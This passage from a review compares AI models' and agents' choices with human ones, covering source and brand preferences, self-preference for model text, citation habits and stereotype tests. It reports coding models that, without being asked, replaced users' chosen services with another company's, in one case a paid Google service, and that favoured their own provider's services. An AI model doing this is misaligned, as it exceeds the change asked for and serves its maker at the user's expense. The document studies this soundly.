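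A decoy is an option that few people want but that makes another look better, such as a medium popcorn that costs almost as much as the large. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) cites studies in which decoys shifted people's choices by 20 to 30 per cent, and describes the effect in language models as consistent with that. Affonso's own market simulation replaces the agent with a formula that has biases built in, so it cannot show whether real agents are swayed by decoys. To classify this bias, researchers would have to show people and agents the same page with and without a decoy, and compare how far each group's choices shift.

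## Preferences for brands, sources and AI-written text

The offers and documents an agent compares also include names, such as those of the shop selling a product, the journal that published a paper or the company running a cloud service. A product bias is a consistent preference for certain brands, products or suppliers when the offers are otherwise equal. A source preference is a tendency to favour an item because of the site, outlet or journal it comes from. These two preferences and a preference for AI-written text are the main candidates for novel biases.

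### Changing only the name

A swap test shows whether a name affects a choice. The researcher changes only the name attached to the content and counts how often the choice follows the name.

Suppose a model must pick the better of two news stories, one labelled *Post* and the other *Herald*. The researcher runs four trials, covering both ways of assigning the labels and both orders of the stories. A model that always picks the same story, or always picks the first one shown, will pick each label twice. A model that picks the *Post* all four times is choosing by label.

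Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six companies. The models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, were mostly small and dated from 2025 or earlier. They chose between news stories with the same meaning but different outlets, and likewise between research papers from different journals and products from different shops. A source's score was the share of its comparisons in which the model chose it.

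The larger models had strong preferences and ranked the sources similarly. The smallest Llama and Qwen models hardly distinguished between sources.

The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the topic was health, but 19 per cent when it was computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97 per cent of its comparisons for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. A sensible person would use reputations in roughly the same way, since a medical journal has no special expertise in computer vision.

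Other preferences are harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its full name, but only 53 per cent of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date.

In a more realistic test, the models chose among real articles on 3,855 news events. For each event, the website AllSides had collected one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from the centre and one from the right. Most of the larger models favoured the left and centre outlets. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices followed the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often when they carried a left-leaning or centrist label. Some of the political slant that earlier researchers found in models' news choices may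 therefore be trust in particular outlets rather than agreement with what they publish.

Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left and centre outlets. The models' stated rankings of sources often differed from the rankings their choices revealed, so asking them directly was not a reliable way to check their preferences.

### Searching the real web

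In a real search, an agent may choose one site more often because its items are better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, controlled for this by comparing items that met the same requirements. They gave twelve agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and the agents searched the web and selected from up to ten results at a time. The models were as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

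A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers then rotated each list of results so that each item appeared once in each position, and compared how often agents selected each of two matched items when it was in a given position.

A site that mostly competes with unpopular sites would look good in a simple average. To correct for this, Song and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each site a rating β, set to zero for the average site. They then converted the rating into a preference score:

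*score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))*

The number ν reflects how often an agent selects both items or neither. With invented values of β = 0.5 and ν = 2, the score is 0.12, which means the agent selects the site's items 12 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average site.

All twelve agents favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Among the four most common sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of agent and site showed a statistically clear preference. The median score was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. All twelve agents favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

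To test whether users end up with worse items, the researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. They counted only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The table gives the median across agents and domains.

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Agent selected the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
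| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

The site's name may not explain the whole difference between 68 and 2 per cent. A favoured site's listings might also be clearer or more detailed, and the researchers used the same agents' choices to identify the favoured sites.

To isolate the effect of the site name, Song and colleagues paired equally suitable items, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the site names while keeping the titles and descriptions. In shopping, agents chose items between 19 and 65 percentage points more often under the favoured name, depending on the agent. The gap for GPT-5.6 Luna was 27 points, so if it always chose one of the two items, it chose the one with the favoured name about 63 per cent of the time. The gaps were smaller for hotels (3 to 24 points, some possibly due to chance) and for papers (9 to 21 points).

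### Filling gaps with reputation

An agent may have a good reason to choose a shop by its name. When a user set a price limit and the search result did not show the price, agents sometimes said they chose a shop because it was usually cheap, which is a guess a person might also make.

If guesses like this explain the preference, showing the price should weaken it. Song and colleagues tested this on five models by adding the same suitable price to both products. In separate tests, they left the price out and told the model either that the web address had nothing to do with the price or that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the favoured shop.

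| Model | No change | Same price shown | "Address unrelated to price" | "The avoided shop is cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Showing the price weakened the preference in every model, so guesses about price explain part of it, though only a small part in Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the remaining preference could reflect differences between the products, or assumptions about delivery and returns.

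The neutral instruction made almost no difference. Describing the avoided shop as cheap worked better, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know which shop the agent avoids. Retrieving the missing information before the agent chooses is more practical. In a training experiment, rebalancing the data also reduced an existing preference for Amazon.

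As in the mock shop, specific instructions about what the user wants can change an agent's choices. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price while choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent.

### Cloud services, languages and libraries

Coding agents make similar choices when they decide which companies' services a program will use. The user may never notice such a choice, and reversing it later can mean rewriting much of the program.

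In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write programs for thirty kinds of task, such as speech recognition and file storage. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the models spread their choices across service providers. The index is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one provider gets everything.

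The median index was 0.80. For comparison, the index would be 0.81 if one of ten providers got 91 out of 100 programs and the others got one each. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6 per cent of its speech recognition programs. But a high index does not prove bias, because one service may suit the task best.

The models also replaced services that users had already chosen. Zhang and colleagues asked them to debug, translate or extend existing programs, and in 2 per cent of more than 571,000 responses the model switched to another company's service without being asked. One of the researchers had earlier asked Gemini to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech recognition tool, and Gemini rewrote it to use a paid Google service. In a follow-up with people, 87 per cent accepted the code without noticing such a replacement.

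On a set of prompts that included many known to trigger replacements, the models replaced the original service in 25 to 39 per cent of responses. Asking for a fair and objective answer again failed to help, and raised the rate in all seven models, to between 36 and 51 per cent. Explicitly telling the models to keep the original service lowered it to between 3 and 15 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with market shares to see whether the models simply reflect the market. Amazon had 32 per cent of the cloud market and appeared in over 30 per cent of the models' programs for cloud hosting. Microsoft's Azure had 23 per cent of the market but appeared in only 2 per cent of the programs. But market share is a poor human baseline, because it doesn't show what programmers would choose for the same short task. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which may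 have steered the models away from some commercial ones.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, found a similar concentration in how eight models from 2024 or earlier chose libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. They gave the models hundreds of small Python tasks. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. They used pandas, an established data-handling library, in 58 per cent of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer rival whose following on the code-sharing site GitHub was growing twice as fast.

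Twist and colleagues also asked eight models to write the initial code for five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, which is designed for fast and safe programs. When the researchers asked which language would be best, the models' top recommendation matched the language they used most in only seven of the 40 cases. The models could therefore sometimes name a better language than the one they used.

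Python may sometimes have been a reasonable choice, since familiar tools make a first draft easier to read and maintain. Rapid growth on GitHub is also only a rough sign of quality.

### Models that favour their own company's services

Any model might favour Google simply because Google's services are popular. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) separated popularity from company ties by comparing ten models tied to Google, Microsoft (through OpenAI), Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three that had no such ties: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. If a Google model used Google's services in 60 per cent of its programs and the three independent models did so in 45 per cent, the Google model's score would be the difference, +15 percentage points.

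Six of the ten models clearly favoured their own company's services when writing single pieces of code. This preference was much stronger when they worked as agents building ten-file projects.

| Model | Favoured company | Single pieces of code | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |

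Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less often than the independent models did when writing single pieces of code, but 16.3 points more often when working as an agent. A test on single answers would therefore have missed this preference. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the effect.

Models also tended to keep using the provider they had chosen early in a project. When the first file written by Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service, about 90 per cent of the choices in four later files were also Google services, even though the later tasks did not depend on the first file. Using one provider can be sensible because it means fewer accounts and bills, but four of the five models that Catal and colleagues could compare stuck with their own company's services 30 to 47 percentage points more than independent models that had started with the same provider.

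The comparison doesn't show that any company intended this. Google, for instance, may have trained its models on more code that uses its own services. Some arbitrary preferences for tools also involve no company tie. *BiasBusters*, a 2026 study by Blankenstein and colleagues, found that models favoured particular tools even when others did the same job.

### Text written by models

A model may also prefer an item because of how its description is written. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models saw each pair in both orders.

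Preferring a model's text is not a bias if the text is better, so the researchers asked thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, to make the same kind of choice without knowing which texts a model had written. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written text. The last column labels each result, treating 50 per cent as no preference.

| Text | Written by | People | Models | Label |
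|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | Inverted |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | Inverted |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | Amplified |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | Novel |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | Amplified |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | Mirrored |

With so few people, most of these labels could easily change. The gap for products is the most convincing because it is large and people tended to prefer the human-written descriptions of both models' products. The film result is harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, and the two summaries may have contained different information.

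Laurito and colleagues treat people's preference for model-written text as an upper limit on how much better that text is. This assumption is reasonable for product advertisements, which are meant to appeal to people, but less certain for scientific abstracts, where a model might detect a real advantage that a research assistant misses.

Models seem to prefer model-written text about equally whether they or another model wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing the same data, in which five models served as both writers and choosers. For products, the models chose the model-written text 78.8 per cent of the time in the five combinations where a model judged its own text, and 77.5 per cent of the time in the twenty where it judged another model's.

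Żatuchin tested whether that gap of 1.3 points could be chance by shuffling which chooser counted as the writer's own model. Of the 120 ways to match five choosers to five writers, 29 produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.24). Across all three types of text, the gap was 1.9 points, which was also compatible with chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a gap of 5 points, but it could have missed a smaller one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public.

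Other studies do find that models favour their own writing. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an experiment in which models preferred CVs they had generated to CVs by people or other models. The wider evidence Żatuchin reviews is mixed. In one comparison of twenty models judging texts of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other. There is better evidence that models prefer model-written text in general than that they prefer their own, although the five models behind the main result all date from 2024 or earlier.

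### Are these biases novel?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the preference for model-written text as a new bias that people do not share and that is unlikely to come from the training data. People did not have this preference when the texts described products, but they did lean towards GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries. Żatuchin cites a study in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. People similarly tend to like what is familiar. Because what is predictable to a model depends on its training, the preference could come from the training data even if that data contains no praise of AI writing.

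None of the other preferences has a human baseline on the same task. The human annotators in the search experiment checked only whether items met the requirements, and the coding studies compared models with markets, reference solutions or other models. It is therefore too early to call these preferences novel, and some have a plausible human source.

Khan and colleagues suggest that models learn brands' reputations among people. This would explain why different models rank sources similarly and why they favor a medical journal on medicine. The researchers also looked for a simpler explanation by counting how often each news outlet appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. The counts did not explain the rankings, since Fox News ranked low despite appearing more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. Because the counts did not distinguish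 praise from criticism, this result rules out frequency alone but leaves reputation as a possible cause.

A model's preference for its own company's services is a stronger candidate for a novel bias. Learning reputations from the same public text would not lead Google's models to favour Google and Amazon's to favour Amazon. The public as a whole has no such ties, although a programmer at Google might well favour Google's services too.

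Preferences for popular programming languages and outlets look more like human preferences that models have amplified. Suppose 60 of 100 programmers would choose Python for a task. A model that always gives the most common answer would choose Python every time. Python would still be the most common choice, but the other 40 choices would disappear. Each programmer could be just as consistent as the model, so the gap between the model's 100 per cent and the group's 60 per cent reflects a loss of variety as well as the strength of a preference.

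This loss of variety matters even if every preference began as a human one. People disagree about which news outlets and shops to trust, so a shop that some customers avoid can still sell to others. The search agents disagreed much less. For ten of the twelve most common sites that Song and colleagues examined, no agent favoured a site that another avoided, so a shop that loses a sale with one agent is unlikely to make up for it with another.

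## Which papers models cite, compared with real reference lists

Most preferences for brands and sources have no human baseline, but citations do. Every scientific paper lists the work its authors chose to cite, so researchers can ask a model what it would cite in the same paper and compare the two lists.

Some of these comparisons have led to the claim that models favour recent papers while people favour classics, which would be an inverted bias. There is much better evidence for the claim that models amplify people's preference for well-cited work, which would strengthen the Matthew effect, the tendency of such work to gain further citations.

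### Where the claim about recent papers comes from

The first claim probably comes from *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024), in which Tian, Liu and Bu asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. They compared these with 50 classic papers in each area, which they chose by sorting papers by citations and screening them by hand. In three of the four areas, the models' suggestions were more recent than the classics. The suggestions also had fewer citations on average.

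This comparison cannot show that people favour classics, because the researchers chose classics for the human list. Papers take years to collect citations, so the 50 most-cited papers in a field will nearly always be older than most of what people in the field cite. The prompt also asked for "50 real essays" in the field without mentioning classics. A professor given the same request would probably include some newer papers.

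Tian and colleagues mention a contrary result from a 2023 study by Petiska, in which ChatGPT favoured older, highly cited papers when writing literature reviews in environmental science.

### Hiding the citations in a paper

A fairer test uses the references that authors chose for a particular paper. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. They gave it each paper's abstract and introduction, with the names and dates removed from the citations, and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation. They then looked up the suggestions in Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, to see which existed.

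The 166 papers went online after GPT-4's training cutoff, so it could not have memorised their reference lists. It answered using only what it had learned in training.

About 64 per cent of the suggestions were real papers, and 17 per cent of the suggestions also appeared in the original reference lists. The median citation count of the real suggestions was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The real suggestions were also older, which is the opposite of the first claim. The extra time older papers have had to collect citations does not explain the gap, because it also appeared among papers from the same period. The gap remained after Algaba and colleagues accounted for title length, number of authors and venue.

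Leaving out the invented references may still have widened the gap. Where GPT-4 invented a reference, the paper originally cited tended to have relatively few citations. GPT-4 seems to reproduce references to famous papers correctly and fail on obscure ones, so the suggestions that pass the database check are mostly famous papers.

### Real and invented references

Several of the same researchers addressed this problem in a larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025). Algaba, Holst and colleagues sampled 10,000 journal papers published across the sciences between 1999 and 2021, with 274,951 references in total. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper contained.

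To make the comparison fair, the researchers compared GPT-4o's real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the paper's own most-cited references. If GPT-4o produced 12 real references for a paper that cites 30, they compared those 12 with the 12 most-cited of the 30. GPT-4o's references still had more citations. About 90 per cent of its real suggestions were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year. Over 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, more than twice the rate for the papers' own references.

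The study's summary also reports that GPT-4o preferred more recent references, but the suggested references that exist don't show this preference. They made up only 43 per cent of the suggestions and had the same median year as the authors' references. The invented references had recent dates, which made the list as a whole look newer.

A likely reason is that GPT-4o had learned that researchers cite recent work, but most individual recent papers appeared too rarely in its training data for it to recall them. The suggested papers with recent dates were indeed less likely to exist.

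Although the medians are equal, GPT-4o's real suggestions included fewer papers from before 2000 than the authors' lists did, more from 2000 to 2012 and fewer from the most recent years. *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (2026), in which Mobini, Holst and colleagues reused the data, adds that about 6 per cent of GPT-4o's suggestions came out after the paper they were meant for, so its authors could not have cited them. Without those suggestions, GPT-4o's list would look slightly older.

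Some later papers repeat the finding on recency without this detail. In *Who Gets Cited?*, a study of the gender of cited authors, Jiangen He (2025) writes that models strongly favour "more recent works". Mobini and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, also list recency among the models' preferences.

Newer models also tend to cite popular papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the models' references that actually exist, the median had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. This alone does not show that models amplify a human bias, because researchers also tend to cite papers that are better known than average.

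The two models that invented the most references, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also cited the least popular papers. Newer models may therefore invent fewer references partly because they cite mostly famous papers.

### How a training cutoff makes citations look old

In the machine-learning study, the suggested references that actually existed were older than the papers' own references, while in the larger study they were equally old. The training cutoff could explain much of the difference. Machine-learning researchers cite very recent work, including some from after GPT-4's cutoff, which it could not have suggested. GPT-4o did not have this limitation, because all 10,000 papers in the larger study dated from before its cutoff.

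Suppose a 2025 paper cites ten works, and a model whose training data ends in December 2023 selects references by exactly the same criteria as the paper's authors.

| | Publication years | Average age in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors' references** | 2025, 2025, 2024, 2024, 2024, 2023, 2022, 2021, 2019, 2015 | 2.8 years |
| **Those the model could know** | 2023, 2022, 2021, 2019, 2015 | 5.0 years |

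If the model cites ten works spread over the same years as these five, its citations will look 2.2 years too old, although it isn't biased toward old work. Dropping everything published after 2023 from both lists removes this gap, since both then average 5.0 years.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2025. They removed one sentence at a time from these papers, together with its citations. Six models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then had to write a replacement and name the same number of papers. All the conference papers appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

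Another model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, merely mentioning it, or contrasting with it. Contrasting sentences include disagreements and comparisons with rival methods.

The age gap was largest in contrasting sentences, where the models' real citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the authors', depending on the model. The authors cited the most recent work in these sentences, averaging 2.25 years old, compared with about 3 years elsewhere. A cutoff would produce this pattern, because the competing work cited in a 2025 paper is mostly from the previous year or two.

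Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024. The age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger in contrasting sentences than in other sentences. They don't report how much of the overall age gap remained.

A simple 2024 cutoff therefore does not explain everything. But models may also have learned little about papers from 2022 and 2023, because their training data contains little later work discussing those papers. This could make a model's citations look old even if the model had no bias toward old papers.

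In supporting sentences, the papers the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B cited less-cited papers than the authors did. The study's summary describes the tendencies in both age and popularity as stronger in contrasting sentences, but its figures show this only for age.

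### Softer criticism and fewer friends

The models' replacement sentences also contrasted the work with the cited paper less often than the authors' sentences did, in 11 to 17 per cent of sentences compared with 19 per cent. When the authors' sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5 to 31 per cent of cases. The opposite change, from supporting to contrasting, happened in only 4 to 8 per cent.

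One paper cites a critical study for its claim that language models don't understand other people's minds well enough to act on that understanding. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a sentence saying that models show signs of this understanding, and cited a different study that supports it.

A judging model might read machine-written sentences as friendlier than they are, so three people also labelled 77 pairs of sentences. They too found GPT-5.1's tone softer. By majority vote, 18 per cent of its sentences were contrasting and 55 per cent were supporting, compared with 26 and 37 per cent of the authors' sentences.

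The comparison is not quite fair, because the authors knew their own results and which rivals they had beaten, while the models were given little more than the title and the neighbouring sentences. Adding the full paragraph and the abstract made little difference for GPT-5.1, but an abstract leaves out most of what the authors knew. A better human baseline would be other researchers filling the same gaps.

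Authors also cited themselves or a direct co-author 7 to 10 per cent of the time, while the models cited those people at most 1.6 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the models lack the human bias, because the prompt did not name the authors. The study of 10,000 papers gives better evidence, because GPT-4o was given the authors' names and the real papers it suggested still included fewer self-citations.

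### Which statements seem to need a citation

A writer has to decide whether a statement needs a citation before choosing a paper to cite. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), Ando and Harada gave 402 people and eleven models pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose each kind of sentence. A rate of 50 per cent means no preference.

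| Kind of sentence | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors had tagged it "citation needed" | 58.7% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 74.8% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Contains a person's name | 51.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 41.3% |

People preferred the sentences that editors had tagged, and these three models preferred them more strongly, so the preference is amplified. Ando and Harada suggest that the models learned it from Wikipedia during training. GPT-5 and Claude mirrored the human preference for sentences with numbers, but Mistral Small, at 48 per cent, did not.

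Across all pairs, the models agreed with people 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know whether two people would agree more often than that.

### When the items carry dates

Unlike a model recalling papers from memory, an agent that has just run a search often has a list of dated items to choose from. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how visible dates affect such a choice in seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

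Each model ranked 100 passages by how well they answered a search query. The researchers then added a false date to every passage. The top passage got 1926, the next 1927, and so on to 2025 for the last. The model ranked the passages again with these dates.

Passages moved 2 to 5 places on average, and the largest move was 95 places. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. A model that ranked purely by date would have reversed the list and made the top ten 90 years newer.

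Even these modest shifts may overstate the effect of the dates. The passages in the original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered the top ten was newer than the one it replaced. A model that ignored the dates but ranked slightly differently the second time would also seem to favour newer passages. The experiment did not repeat the ranking without dates, so it can't show how much of the movement was ordinary variation between runs.

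A test with pairs of passages is more convincing. Human judges had rated the two passages in each pair equally relevant. After a model chose one, the researchers dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025, then had the model choose again. The largest Qwen model switched in 9 per cent of pairs and the smallest Llama model in 25 per cent.

Fang and colleagues didn't test human participants, so their results show that models respond to a date, but not that models respond more than people would. A person shown two search results dated 1980 and 2025 might well pick the newer one, and for many questions that would be sensible.

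A more recent experiment put false years on real papers and included people as well as models. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Each prompt showed 30 of them at random, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors, shuffled years and no citation counts. Eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, could each cite at most ten of the 30.

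The 12 most-chosen papers received between 23 and 30 per cent of the models' citations, compared with the 15.6 per cent expected if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured much the same papers. Eight experts completed 53 of the 120 prompts. On those prompts, the top 12 papers received 24.5 to 31.9 per cent of the models' citations and 18.9 per cent of the experts', which is almost exactly what random choice would give with so few prompts.

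The false years seem to have had little influence. In further tests on GPT-5 mini, the content of the papers explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how often the model chose them, so it is unlikely to have a strong preference for recent dates when choosing papers to cite.

The models' shared preferences look novel, since the experts did not show them on the same task. However, one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, and choices that look random can result from haste as well as from a lack of bias. The experiment also doesn't directly test the Matthew effect. All 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations when the researchers collected them, and the models' choices may have matched because they applied similar criteria for a good paper, not because they had memorized which papers were popular.

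### Agents that search and people who use them

An agent that searches before citing can find papers from after its training cutoff, so the age gap might shrink or reverse. Research from 2026 covers how many of the right papers such agents find and how they write about them, but not how old the papers are.

*TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that research agents found with those that experts had cited in survey articles. The best of seven agents found 21 per cent of the cited papers, and the best of three newer agents found 25 per cent. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search on 599 of their gaps, chosen so that a third of the authors' sentences were contrasting. About 10 per cent of GPT-5.1's sentences were contrasting, with or without search.

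There is more evidence on scientists who use AI tools. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues followed scientists who posted preprints up to June 2024. They compared each scientist's references before and after signs of AI-assisted writing first appeared in their abstracts, using scientists without such signs as a control group. After the signs appeared, the cited works were about 0.4 years newer and no more popular. Similarly, after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Bing users who visited a large preprint server opened papers that were about 0.2 years newer, relative to Google users.

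Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI tools broaden what scientists read. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports that AI-assisted papers cite more references on a wider range of topics. But scientists who take up AI early may have cited differently even before they used it. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 71,133 authors by comparing those whose abstracts consistently showed fewer signs of AI than expected with the rest.

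| Average age of cited works | Before 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer signs of AI than expected** | 10.5 years | 10.6 years |
| **As many signs as expected, or more** | 9.75 years | 9.0 years |

The gap was 1.6 years in 2025–2026, but almost half of it existed before 2023. The rest arose because the second group began citing newer work. AI tools may have caused this shift, though the same authors may also have moved into faster-changing topics.

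These findings don't contradict the tests on models. A scientist may use AI only to polish the prose, or may reject most of its suggestions. Scientists who check their references should also remove the invented ones with recent dates, but not everybody checks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found traces of invented references in real papers on a large scale.

### Popularity is amplified, but age is not inverted

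The results on age fit together once the tasks are separated.

| What the model did | Could it know the newest papers? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled references for machine-learning papers | No | Real ones older than the authors' |
| Recalled references for papers from 1999–2021 | Mostly | Real ones had the same median year, invented ones were newer |
| Recalled references for papers from 2025 | No | Real ones older than the authors' |
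| Ranked passages with false dates | Not needed | Newer dates moved up, no people tested |

The evidence does not show that people lean towards old work or that models lean towards new work, so this is not an inverted bias. In the sample of 10,000 papers, the real references came most often from the five years before publication. In the conference papers from 2025, they averaged only two or three years old. The averages of about ten years in the study by Chen and colleagues are higher partly because a few very old references raise the mean.

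Even these figures do not prove that people prefer recent work, because scientists publish more papers every year, and someone who cited at random from everything ever published would also cite many recent ones. Measuring a preference for age would require comparing the references with all the relevant papers available at the time. The studies do show that the real papers models cite from memory are about as old as the authors' references, or older.

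The evidence that models amplify the human bias toward popular papers is much stronger. Comparisons with real reference lists consistently found this effect, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1. The larger GPT-4o study also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that dropping the invented references leaves only the famous ones. The main exception is contrasting sentences, where the gap between models and humans was small or reversed.

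The cause could be memory rather than preference. Without search, a model can name only the papers it remembers, and famous papers appear far more often in its training text. Copying its suggestions adds to the Matthew effect in either case. But if memory is the cause, good search results should reduce the bias, whereas a preference for famous papers would remain. Nobody has yet tested this by giving researchers and current agents the same search results and comparing what they cite.

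## Tests of stereotypes and hiring decisions

With hiring, as with citations, researchers can compare models with people making real decisions. They have long sent employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name or another sign of identity, then counted the replies, and they can give the same kind of application to a model. The other main design is the association test, which researchers use to look for stereotypes that might lie behind such decisions.

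### Association tests

In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words using two keys. One round might assign men's names and career words to the same key, and another might pair women's names with career words. People who associate careers with men tend to be slower or make more mistakes in the second round.

A model's response time doesn't indicate associations the way a person's does, so researchers look at its choices. They might give it a man's name, a woman's name and a list of words, and ask it to put one of the names next to each word. Suppose a model puts the man's name next to 8 of 10 career words and 2 of 10 family words. Its score is the difference between the two shares, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that ignored gender, or always wrote the same name, would score zero.

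Models that reject a stereotype when asked about it directly often still show it in indirect tests. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite an experiment that gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death. The same models described African Americans in positive terms when asked about them directly.

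Association tests can show that a model's stereotype is in the same direction as people's, but not whether it is stronger, because people are scored on speed and errors and models on word choices. A model that has to put a name next to "wedding" also has no other information about the person, and might not use the stereotype when it has a full résumé.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering cut their bias by up to 91 per cent, but the effect varied with the model and the stereotype, and between social and non-social association tests. Perhaps models detect a stereotype while reasoning and then avoid it. If so, the improvement may not carry over to decisions where the stereotype is harder to detect.

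### What employers do

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the field experiments on human employers. More than 140 studies in 30 countries show that employers widely discriminate by race and ethnicity and that this has changed little over the years. In one experiment with over 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

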